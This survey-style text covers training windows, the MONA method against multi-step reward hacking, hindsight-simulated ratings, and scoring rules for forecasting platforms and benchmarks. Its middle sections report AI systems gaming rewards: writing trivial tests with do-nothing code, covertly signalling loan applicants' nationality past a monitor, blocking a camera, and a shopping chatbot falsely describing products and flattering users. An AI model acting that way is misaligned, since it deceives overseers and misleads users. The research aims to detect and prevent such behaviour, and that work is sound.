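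Q-learning sometimes led to cooperation without any selection. With γ = 0, it records the average reward that has followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. A learner that tends to cooperate usually does so just after cooperating, which raises the average for cooperation. If defecting comes to have the higher average, the learner defects several times in a row. It gets ½ the first time but −½ each time after that, which brings the average for defecting back down.

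In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner ended up cooperating most of the time. The researchers had given it an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without such a starting point, it always learned to defect. The result shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is only weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in practice.

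### Recommendations and context swapping

The researchers also built a simple model of a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article makes them more interested in its topic, and readers return more often if they like the articles at the top of the page. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a reader will click. It can improve its accuracy by learning readers' tastes, but also by changing those tastes or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

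Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders trained with selection every ten steps with 20 trained without it, and repeated the comparison 20 times. With selection, accuracy improved faster, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers narrowed more quickly. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically had only one type of reader.

More accurate recommenders might change their audiences more even without selection, so the researchers also compared equally accurate recommenders. Selection led to larger changes in readers' interests and in the audience above 60 per cent accuracy, but smaller changes at low accuracy. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive. But the researchers built the effects on readers into the model, and the results held only if the audience changed faster than individual tastes, so the experiment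 can't show how large the problem is in a real news service.

To remove the incentive, the researchers tried *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates in one copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy in time to benefit from its own earlier action.

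In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection and stopped Q-learners from settling into cooperation. But with only ten learners and selection after every step, they still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the news model, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes that came with selection, and made learning worse for recommenders trained without selection. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this task because each copy's audience changes in its own way, and the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for another.

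Other kinds of selection could have a similar effect. A company might train a chatbot on ratings of single replies but release whichever version brings the most users back the following month. That choice would favour behaviour that brings users back, even though no training update uses results from that far ahead. Carlsmith expects such outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than the updates in many cases, since researchers choose among a few versions while training makes many small adjustments. But he recommends checking the details of a training process and running experiments before assuming that its incentivised episode is short.

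### Replacing later rewards with approval

A purely myopic agent is of little use for tasks that need planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, propose a way round this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent still learns only from the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. In place of the current reward plus all expected later rewards, the agent maximises

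r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

In the six-step task, for example, a myopic agent takes Early's reward of 5, because Late's first step gives none. If the overseer sees that Late leads to 7 and gives its first step an approval of 7, the agent chooses Late, but if the overseer doesn't see where Late leads, the agent still chooses Early.

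MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want, and it is multi-step if it needs at least two actions that wouldn't be enough on their own. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks. In the two tasks with language models, MONA and ordinary training received the same rewards. Only ordinary training used the reward for the second step to update the first step as well, so the comparison isolates the effect of the window.

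| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests, and programs that pass them but don't solve the problem | Lower measured reward but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application, then accept or reject it | Summaries that covertly signal the applicant's nationality | Decisions that don't depend on nationality |
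| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | An agent that blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | An agent that pushes in one box |

In the programming task, the model got a reward for writing valid tests and another for writing code that passed them. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was often writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model with MONA had no incentive to make its tests easy, and its programs did better on tests that the researchers held back. Both results come from ten training runs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task to improve with training, and they think this instruction affected what it tried during training.

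In the loan task, the researchers chose the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same.

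The camera task runs for up to 50 steps on a four-by-four grid. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. Pushing in one box in 5 steps would return 0.95, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes in 15 steps would return 1.85. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for agents trained with PPO, using data released with the original study. With ordinary training, agents hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

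Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had worked only because the agents never came across the hack. They started MONA from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. A long window doesn't guarantee hacking. In a test that the researchers describe as inconclusive, two bidding agents could have raised their rewards by letting each other win auctions cheaply. They tried this during ordinary training but never settled on it.

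### What approval costs and where it fails

MONA gives up some reward almost by definition, since it doesn't directly maximise the total as ordinary training does. In the loan task, it gives up the difference between about 0.4 and whatever the model can gain by using nationality, which the designer is happy to lose. In other tasks, the agent may miss a good plan that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA would have been unlikely to find it.

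An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the return an expert would expect to get after that action. The MONA paper proves that an agent that perfectly maximises the immediate reward plus this approval does at least as well as the expert. At each step, the agent can choose a better action than the expert would, but it relies on the expert's estimate of what each action leads to.

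The approval doesn't have to be perfect. In the camera task, the researchers added random noise to it and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With more noise, the agent needed a longer window to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some window lengths gave strong performance without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer window to solve the task.

Approval has to come from a forecast, though, rather than from observed results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result served as the approval for that summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It still optimised only one step, but its reward for that step now depended on what happened next. The effective window therefore depends on what goes into each reward as well as on γ.

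An overseer who consults a more powerful forecaster may have the same problem. In the researchers' example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then pass that prediction on as approval without knowing the reason for it.

Collecting approval from people at every step would be expensive, so developers would probably train a model to provide it. Heath tested this in the camera task with one classifier that predicts intended behaviour and another that predicts hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. An agent that seldom completes the task has few chances to cheat, so the result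 doesn't show whether learned approval would prevent hacking in a competent agent.

MONA also can't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that returns the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. A chatbot that flatters its user gets its reward immediately, so a shorter window doesn't reduce its incentive to flatter.

### When short-term ratings mislead

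In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Since several things changed at once, the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the focus on short-term feedback.

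Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of short-term ratings more directly in *RLHS*. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who can't see all of a product's features. An evaluator who rates the chatbot straight after the conversation has to guess whether the purchase will turn out well, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In simulations, training on such ratings raised satisfaction while the real value of the purchases fell. One chatbot falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

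Their alternative is *hindsight simulation*. After the conversation, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its outcome, and the evaluator sees that outcome before giving a rating. The simulated outcome depends on the product's actual features, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by misdescribing them. Both the evaluator and the customer were language models during training, but the researchers tested the trained chatbots on 200 people.

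Participants had to find a product that met a given requirement. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Real value was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
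|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The differences in the other three rows are large and statistically significant. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the products either met a stated requirement or didn't. Advice on a career or a medical treatment may take years to prove right or wrong, and a simulator may predict its effects poorly.

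Long windows can also encourage a chatbot to ask useful questions. If a user asks for help with an essay without saying who will read it, a chatbot scored on its next reply gains by writing something at once, while one scored on the finished essay may gain by asking about the reader first. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and others train models by simulating how a conversation might continue after each reply and basing the reply's reward on the simulated conversations. In their study with 201 people, the method raised user satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent.

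### Choosing between short and long windows

The results from MONA and hindsight simulation seem to conflict because the agent can corrupt a different measure in each. Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes, while Liang and colleagues found that chatbots became more honest when ratings depended on outcomes. A shopping chatbot can easily influence a customer's first impression, but it can't change a television's resolution. The programming model writes the tests that later determine its reward, so it can influence the later measure.

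Farquhar and colleagues discuss hindsight feedback but prefer forecasts for future systems with superhuman abilities, combined with other methods for preventing single-step hacks. They worry that such a system might make bad outcomes look good. Hindsight simulation depends on the evaluator recognising a bad outcome on seeing it, which is easy when a television has the wrong resolution but much harder when a program contains a flaw that no test detects.

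Whether a long window is worth the risk also depends on how much damage a harmful plan could do. Suppose a long window might lead an agent to a valuable plan worth 10 that no overseer would have approved, or to a harmful plan that scores well but does damage of 1,000. The long window is then worth the risk only if the valuable plan is more than 100 times as likely as the harmful one. If the damage is only 20, the valuable plan has to be more than twice as likely. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because the possible damage was limited and developers could usually detect hacking and correct the reward. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

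A window of intermediate length isn't always a safe compromise. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the path that looks better over two steps is worse over three. In the camera task, longer windows improved the agent's performance but also made it more likely to hack, so the designer would have to be able to detect hacking to find the window length at which it starts.

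Developers can also train on a short window and use later outcomes only to check the result. For instance, OpenAI could have trained on single replies and then looked at how users fared over several weeks before releasing the model. This would reveal some delayed harms without rewarding the model for influencing the later measure. But if the developer trains many versions and keeps the one with the best later results, the check becomes a form of selection, like the outer loop in population-based training. Rejecting only versions that do clear harm would add less selection pressure than releasing the highest scorer out of a hundred.

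## Time-averaged scores for forecasts

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open ask people how likely future events are, such as a president leaving office by December. A question may stay open for months, and forecasters can change their answers at any time. Once the outcome is known, the platform scores the forecast that stood on each day and combines the daily scores into one number. Under some ways of combining them, forecasters get a better expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe.

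### Scoring a single forecast

The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. A 70 per cent forecast of Yes scores 0.09 if the answer is Yes and 0.49 if it is No. Good Judgment Open adds up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles these figures. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better and 0 is perfect. Confident mistakes score very badly. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, going from 99 to 99.9 per cent gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if not.

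Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe q and report p, their expected Brier score is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², which is lowest when p = q. A rule that rewarded forecasters with a score equal to the probability they gave the actual outcome would not be proper. Someone who thinks a die has a one in six chance of landing on 6 would expect to score 0.72 by reporting that probability and 0.83 by reporting zero.

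### Why platforms average over time

If only the last forecast counts, people have no reason to forecast before the final day, when the answer may be nearly obvious. Averaging a person's scores over the days on which they had a forecast doesn't solve this, since someone who joins on the last day is scored only on the easiest day. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) introduced a rule that rewarded people for forecasting early and for being right as much of the time as possible. The disadvantage was that a last-minute forecast had very little effect.

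The table compares several rules on a ten-day question that stays open to the end and resolves Yes. The first forecaster reports 70 per cent on day 1 and never changes it. The second starts at 60 per cent and moves to 90 on day 6. The third joins on day 10 with 95 per cent. The scores are Metaculus's *Baseline scores*, which rescale the log score so that a forecast of 50 per cent gets 0 and certainty in the right answer gets 100. Days without a forecast count as 0, except in the first row, which leaves them out.

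| Rule | Never updates | Updates on day 6 | Joins on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over days with a forecast | 49 | 56 | **93** |
| Average over all ten days | 49 | **56** | 9 |
| Day 3 only | **49** | 26 | 0 |
| Day 10 only | 49 | 85 | **93** |
| Average over all ten days, with day n weighted by n | 49 | **69** | 17 |

### When the answer closes the question

Averaging scores over time can reward dishonest forecasts if one answer closes the question early. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening on day 1 of a ten-day question and cannot happen later. If it happens, the question closes at once with the answer Yes. Otherwise the question stays open until day 10, and the forecaster can safely report zero from day 2.

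Suppose the platform averages the Brier score over the days until the question closes. If the answer is Yes, the day-1 forecast p is the only one that counts, and the score is (1 − p)². If the answer is No, the other nine days score 0, and the average is p²/10. The expected score is therefore

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²/10 = 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.09p²

which is lowest at p = 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent. Reporting 53 per cent gives an expected score of 0.047, while an honest 10 per cent gives 0.082. The cause resembles the incentive to stop while a mean reward is high, since the outcome affects how many days the platform divides by.

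Averaging over all ten scheduled days restores the incentive to be honest. A Yes on day 1 now gives (1 − p)²/10, because the nine days after closing count as 0. The expected score becomes 0.01(1 − p)² + 0.09p², which is lowest when p is 10 per cent. Reporting 53 per cent would triple the expected score, from 0.009 to 0.027.

More generally, suppose a day's forecast has an average weight of w₁ in the final score if the answer is Yes and w₀ if it is No. Under either the Brier or the log score, the best report for a forecaster who believes q is

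p = qw₁ / (qw₁ + (1 − q)w₀)

For any q between 0 and 1, this equals q only if the two weights are the same. So each day's weight must not depend on the outcome, though different days can have different weights. For example, a platform can count day 10 ten times as much as day 1 if it decides this in advance. Closing early is also harmless if the reason is unrelated to the outcome, such as a server failure.

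The problem is worst when only the last forecast before closing counts. In the ten-day example, the day-1 forecast then has a weight of 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No, so the best report is 100 per cent.

### The flaw at Good Judgment Open

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. In their example, an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening at the end of two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. The forecast for the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the answer is Yes, but only 2/52 of it if the answer is No, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74 per cent in those weeks instead of 10 per cent.

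The best report approaches 100 per cent as the early period shrinks relative to the question's full length. Sempere and Lawsen say that someone who believes an event has a 1 per cent chance should report 99.86 per cent if it can happen only on the first day of a two-year question. That figure seems to be a slip, since the formula gives 88 per cent, but 88 per cent is still far above what the forecaster believes.

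The flaw also affects events that can happen on any day. In another of their examples, an event has a 25 per cent chance of happening on each of four days, if it hasn't happened already. The table shows which report has the best expected score at the start of each day, if the question is still open.

| Day | True probability of Yes | Best report, averaging until closing | Best report, averaging over all four days |
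|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 84% | 68% |
| 2 | 58% | 68% | 58% |
| 3 | 44% | 48% | 44% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Sempere and Lawsen use this case to show that the rule can reward *extremising*, which means moving forecasts away from 50 per cent. They compare honest forecasts, which match the true probabilities, with forecasts of 75, 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and report expected scores of 0.193 and 0.182 respectively. (The listed forecasts actually give 0.185, which is still the better score.) But the gain comes entirely from the higher forecasts on days 1 and 2, and the lower ones on days 3 and 4 make the score worse. The rule therefore rewards overstating the probability of the outcome that closes the question early, and rewards extremising only when this also moves the forecast away from 50 per cent.

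The rule appears to have remained in use until at least August 2023, the date of Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The platform averages a person's daily Brier scores, subtracts the crowd's median score for the same days, and multiplies the difference by the share of possible days on which the person had a forecast. Questions about whether something will happen "before" or "by" a date generally close as soon as it happens, and the account of scoring mentions no correction for this. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't correct for early closing, because a forecaster has almost no control over that score.

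Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the issue during the tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, but other participants voted against correcting it. Good Judgment also said that its in-house platform for *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, uses a proper rule.

There is little evidence that people exploit the flaw. Sempere and Lawsen cite a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's forecast began too high, as expected if forecasters were responding to the incentive. They doubt that anyone exploited the flaw deliberately, though people may learn from a flawed score without noticing the flaw. One question isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from an ordinary overestimate.

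Their simulations concern a different incentive, which arises when a tournament gives prizes only to the top few. In a five-question tournament against 30 others, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and reported them finished in the top three 13.5 per cent of the time. Distorting two of the forecasts raised this to 17.3 per cent. A gamble can help because finishing fourth wins no more than finishing last. With more than about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

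### Metaculus's repair

Metaculus sets the score to 0 for every day between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date and includes those days in the average, which it calls *score truncation*. Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same fix but use the word in the opposite sense, saying that platforms should not "truncate" the participation rate.

Metaculus illustrates the fix with the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" This question can resolve early only as Yes, so without the extra days, a forecaster could gain by starting close to 100 per cent and lowering the forecast later. Including those days makes each day work like a separate question whose weight is known in advance.

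A good forecast can get a disappointingly low score if the question resolves early. Someone who reports 90 per cent on a ten-day question that resolves Yes after one day has a Baseline score of 85 for that day but 8.5 for the question, because the forecast stood for only one of the ten scheduled days. The penalty for a confident mistake shrinks in the same way.

The repair also works only if the closing date doesn't depend on the outcome. Good Judgment Open sets provisional closing dates for some questions and postpones them if, for example, parties take longer than expected to choose a prime minister. If some answers are more likely than others to cause a delay, dividing by the final number of days would reintroduce the flaw.

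### Coverage, hidden periods and spot scores

Under a fixed time average, someone who expects to score above 0 gains by starting early and by updating when there is news. Metaculus has also rewarded early forecasts through *coverage*, the fraction of a question's lifetime for which a person has a forecast in place. In tournaments that ended before March 2024, a person's share of the prize money was proportional to their coverage multiplied by e^score, where the score compared them with the median forecaster. If two people had the same score but one had half the other's coverage, that person got half as much money.

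Newer tournaments use the *Peer score*, which is 100 times the average difference between a person's log score and those of the other forecasters. Days and questions without a forecast count as 0. The organisers add up each person's scores and divide the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. People with negative totals get nothing. Someone with a total of 20 gets four times as much as someone with 10, so squaring strengthens the incentive to start early and answer every question. It also gives some forecasters a reason to gamble, but Metaculus expects that, with enough independent questions, this will matter little and only for people with totals near 0.

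Rewards for taking part can also encourage copying. The crowd's combined forecast is usually better than most individual ones, so someone who repeats it can score well without adding information. One co-author of the 2021 paper, then among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, thought that under the points system of the time a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying.

Many Metaculus tournaments therefore hide the crowd's forecast for a period at the start. The organisers can make this *hidden period* count for half or even all of a question's coverage. If it counts for half, someone who waits to see the crowd's forecast can't get more than 50 per cent coverage, however short the hidden period is.

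A *spot score* uses only the forecast in place at one moment, usually when Metaculus reveals the crowd's forecast. Forecasters have no incentive to start before then or to update afterwards. Metaculus considers spot scoring suitable for time-limited events where everyone forecasts at once. It also suits comparisons of judgement, since following the news every day after the deadline gives no advantage.

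### Giving later days more weight

*Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors should count for more as a question nears its end, because more information is usually available by then and a late mistake is stronger evidence of poor judgement. Its *linear time-weighted Brier score* multiplies the error on each day t by t, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. Days without a forecast count as if the person had given every answer the same probability.

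The rule ranks someone who starts wrong and ends right above someone who does the reverse. Schuler and colleagues defend this ranking against the objection that early forecasts are more useful for making decisions. They argue that a person who starts with the right answer and then abandons it was probably lucky, so their early forecasts won't be reliable in the long run. That is a reasonable way to measure ability, but an organisation that has to act on early forecasts may still want to reward them more.

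The researchers first tested the score on simulated tournaments with 200 forecasters and ten 90-day questions. Rules that counted missing days matched forecasters' true ability better than an average over active days. The linear version was also among the most consistent. But the simulation assumed that more able forecasters tended to start earlier. When the researchers removed the links between ability and other traits, including how late forecasters started, the time-weighted scores lost their advantage.

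The rules were then applied to 414,168 scores from 9,694 people on 498 questions in the Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2011 to 2015. The ordinary Brier score, averaged over active days, was moderately associated with the rules that took timing into account (0.63 to 0.69, on a measure similar to a correlation). Those rules were closely associated with one another (0.94 to 1.00). An unweighted average that assigned equal probabilities to the outcomes on missing days gave almost the same results as the linear version (0.99). How a platform treats missing days therefore seems to matter much more than whether it gives later days extra weight.

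The scoring rule also affected which interventions appeared to work. Training in probability and working in teams slightly improved the ordinary Brier score but had no clear association with the scores that counted missing days. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings may have delayed people's first forecasts.

They recommend the linear version as the default, partly because it gave the largest advantage to teams of superforecasters. But this reasoning assumes that a better measure should favour superforecasters more, and their advantage was only slightly larger than under the unweighted average. Superforecasters may also spend more time on the platform, which would help them under any rule that penalises missing days.

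Schuler and colleagues present the score as strictly proper, which is true if the number of days is fixed in advance. The flaw gets worse if an early Yes shortens the question and the platform divides by the sum of the weights up to that point. In the ten-day example, the day-1 forecast then has a weight of 1 if the answer is Yes and 1/55 if it is No, so the best report is 86 per cent instead of 53. Dividing by 55 in both cases returns the best report to 10 per cent.

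### Scoring AI forecasters

Tests of AI forecasters often use one forecast per question and average the Brier scores over all questions. The flaw in time-averaging can't arise in these tests, but a fair comparison with people still requires forecasts that cover similar periods. If a platform scores a person on every day a question is open and a researcher scores a model only on a few chosen dates, the difference in their scores may partly reflect how easy the question was on those dates.

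The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* compares language models with superforecasters on a Brier Index, where higher is better. The best models gained 2.4 percentage points between October 2024 and October 2025, which left them 2.7 points behind the superforecasters. If that trend continued, they would catch up in about May 2027. Extrapolating Brier scores instead gives March 2027, and the institute attributes the two-month difference to its method of extrapolation.

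Early resolution causes a different problem in *backtests*, where researchers test a model on past questions as if they were still open. Suppose 100 separate ten-day questions each have a 10 per cent chance of resolving Yes on day 1 and otherwise resolve No on day 10. A researcher who collects all the resolved questions on day 5 will find about ten, and every answer will be Yes. A model that always reports 100 per cent will get a perfect score, while one that reports the true probability of 10 per cent will score badly.

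*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in published datasets. For example, a researcher in 2025 could mark the answer to "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" as No because she had died in 2022, but could not have marked it as Yes until 2026. A model that knew it was being tested in 2025 could therefore deduce that the answer was No. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one dataset and 10 per cent in another had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer. The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test.

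The cut-off date of the information given to a model can also reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher always supplies news until one month before each question resolves, and a question asks whether two countries will sign a treaty by the end of December. If they signed in April, the model gets news up to March, and if they never signed, it gets news up to November. A model that has learned this pattern could infer a Yes from the March cut-off alone.

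Paleka and colleagues also warn that benchmarks can reward bets on related questions. If many questions depend on an election with two equally likely winners, a model that assumes the same winner throughout has an even chance of an excellent score. It is more likely to top the ranking than a model that reports its true uncertainty, even though its expected score is worse. Prizes for the top three forecasters create the same incentive for people.

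These studies show that the incentives exist, but not that any model has learned to exploit the time-averaging flaw. A direct test would train two copies of a model to update forecasts daily, one with scores averaged until each question closes and the other with scores averaged over the scheduled period. If the first copy learned to exploit the flaw, it would give higher early probabilities than the second to events that close a question, even when both had the same information.

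## Time budgets and checkpoints in benchmarks

A benchmark designer decides when to stop a test and which of a system's results to count, much as a forecasting platform decides which days to score. These choices can change which system ranks first. But the score affects a system's behavior only if someone uses it to train the system, choose between versions of the system or write the system's instructions.

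Suppose a benchmark cuts its time limit from eight hours to two, and two trained coding agents take it again. If nobody tells them about the limit, they work exactly as before, and only their ranking can change. Their developer could change how later agents behave by training them on the two-hour score, or by releasing whichever of ten versions scored best on it. Mentioning the limit in the instructions could change behaviour immediately, since a language model can infer that it should submit something before time runs out. That effect ends when the instructions no longer mention the limit, because the model hasn't changed.

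### One run, several scores

Suppose a researcher tests two learners at six checkpoints during training. Sprinter improves quickly and then collapses, while Climber improves slowly.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | 10 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Climber | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 |

The next table compares them under five rules. The area under the learning curve comes from joining the scores with straight lines, with checkpoints one unit apart.

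| Rule | Sprinter | Climber |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 20 | **45** |
| Best score so far | **60** | 45 |
| Average over the run | **35** | 25 |
| Area under the learning curve | **195** | 125 |
| Average of the last three checkpoints | 33 | **38** |

The time limit also matters. If training had stopped at any of the first four checkpoints, Sprinter would have had the higher final score.

The average and the area usually agree when runs are equally long, but they can disagree when one run is shorter. If Sprinter stops after three checkpoints, its average rises to 37 and stays above Climber's, but its area falls to 75, well below Climber's.

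The best score across checkpoints suits a developer who can save the highest-scoring version and use it unchanged. It also tends to be too high, because the top score often comes from a lucky test. If a learner's true level stays at 50 and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 20 tests averages about 59. Testing the chosen version again removes this bias.

### Atari: the best version or the latest games

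Researchers have used all of these rules on Atari games, which were a standard test of reinforcement learning for years. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) compared the ways people reported results on a suite of 60 games. The earliest studies trained an agent for a fixed period and then tested it. The DQN team tested their agent regularly during training and reported the best version, a method many others copied. A later group proposed reporting the area under the learning curve.

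Results on the game Centipede show how much the scoring rule can matter. A learner with hand-designed image features reached a high score early, then lost most of its skill. DQN performed more steadily, but its best score was much lower. Both the best score and the area under the learning curve favour the first learner, and neither shows this loss of skill.

Machado and colleagues recommend averaging an agent's scores over the last 100 games before it reaches 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames of training. Playing 200 million frames at normal speed would take about 38 days. This method rewards agents that play well while they learn, as the researchers intended. It also penalises an agent that explores during training and plays well only afterwards. A developer who plans to train an agent once and then freeze it might reasonably prefer a separate test after training.

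They also recommend measuring training in frames instead of games. In many Atari games, better players last longer, so if every agent trains for the same number of games, one that improves early gets more experience, which can widen its lead.

The training window in these studies often differed from the evaluation window. The DQN team ended each training episode when the agent lost a life, but scored the agent on whole games. Researchers disagree about whether this helps. It may teach an agent to avoid dying, but Machado and colleagues cite evidence that it can hurt performance. They also note that agents generally get higher total scores when they train on a discounted sum, even though those scores are not discounted. So training on the same window used for scoring doesn't always give the best score.

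### Atari: five minutes, thirty minutes or no limit

Atari studies also differed in how long they let each game last. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that some studies stopped at 5 minutes and others at 30. In easy games such as Atlantis, an agent never dies, so its score is about six times as high with the longer limit. Agents that survive to the limit all get nearly the same score, so the small differences between them are weak evidence of which one plays better.

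The researchers compared Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, with their own extension, Rainbow-IQN. The table shows scores across 58 games, where 0 per cent is a random player's score and 100 per cent is the human world record.

| Time allowed per game | Rainbow: median | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow: mean | Rainbow-IQN: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% | 14.86% | 17.62% |
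| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% | 17.09% | 20.18% |
| No limit | 2.83% | 3.13% | 24.54% | 30.89% |

Rainbow-IQN leads in every row, so the time limit doesn't change the order when both agents have the same one. But Rainbow's median with 30 minutes equals Rainbow-IQN's with 5, and Rainbow with no limit slightly beats Rainbow-IQN with 30 minutes. Someone who took the two scores from papers with different limits could therefore miss the improvement. The 5-minute and 30-minute scores were recorded while training the same agents, so the differences between those rows come only from the evaluation time limit.

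Toromanoff and colleagues recommend no limit on total playing time, partly because people took several hours to set the world records. In practice they allowed 100 hours, and stopped a game after five minutes without reward because bugs can leave some games stuck forever.

Their rule doesn't stop an agent that keeps collecting small rewards. In Bank Heist, the agent found that a bonus reappeared whenever it changed level, and collected it repeatedly until time ran out. It scored poorly, but a longer limit would have raised its total. A rising score therefore doesn't show that an agent is getting further in the game.

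### What counts on the last day

Benchmarks in which a language model runs a simulated business need a rule for valuing leftover stock. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, introduced a test in which an agent starts with $500, orders products, stocks a vending machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Later benchmarks use similar tasks but different rules.

| Benchmark | End of a run | Value of unsold stock |
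|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | 2,000 messages | Wholesale price |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One simulated year | Nothing |
| Business Arena | A set final day | Discounted salvage value |
| CEO Arena | 500 simulated days | Liquidation value |

Suppose the agent paid $1 for a can of drink and can't sell it at the usual price before the end. Under Vending-Bench's rule, selling it for 80 cents lowers the score by 20 cents. The second version counts only the money balance at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so the same sale raises the score by 80 cents. Under that rule, the agent also gains by not buying anything it can't sell in time. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) counts leftover stock at a discounted value. If that value were 50 cents for the can, the agent should accept any price above 50 cents on the last day.

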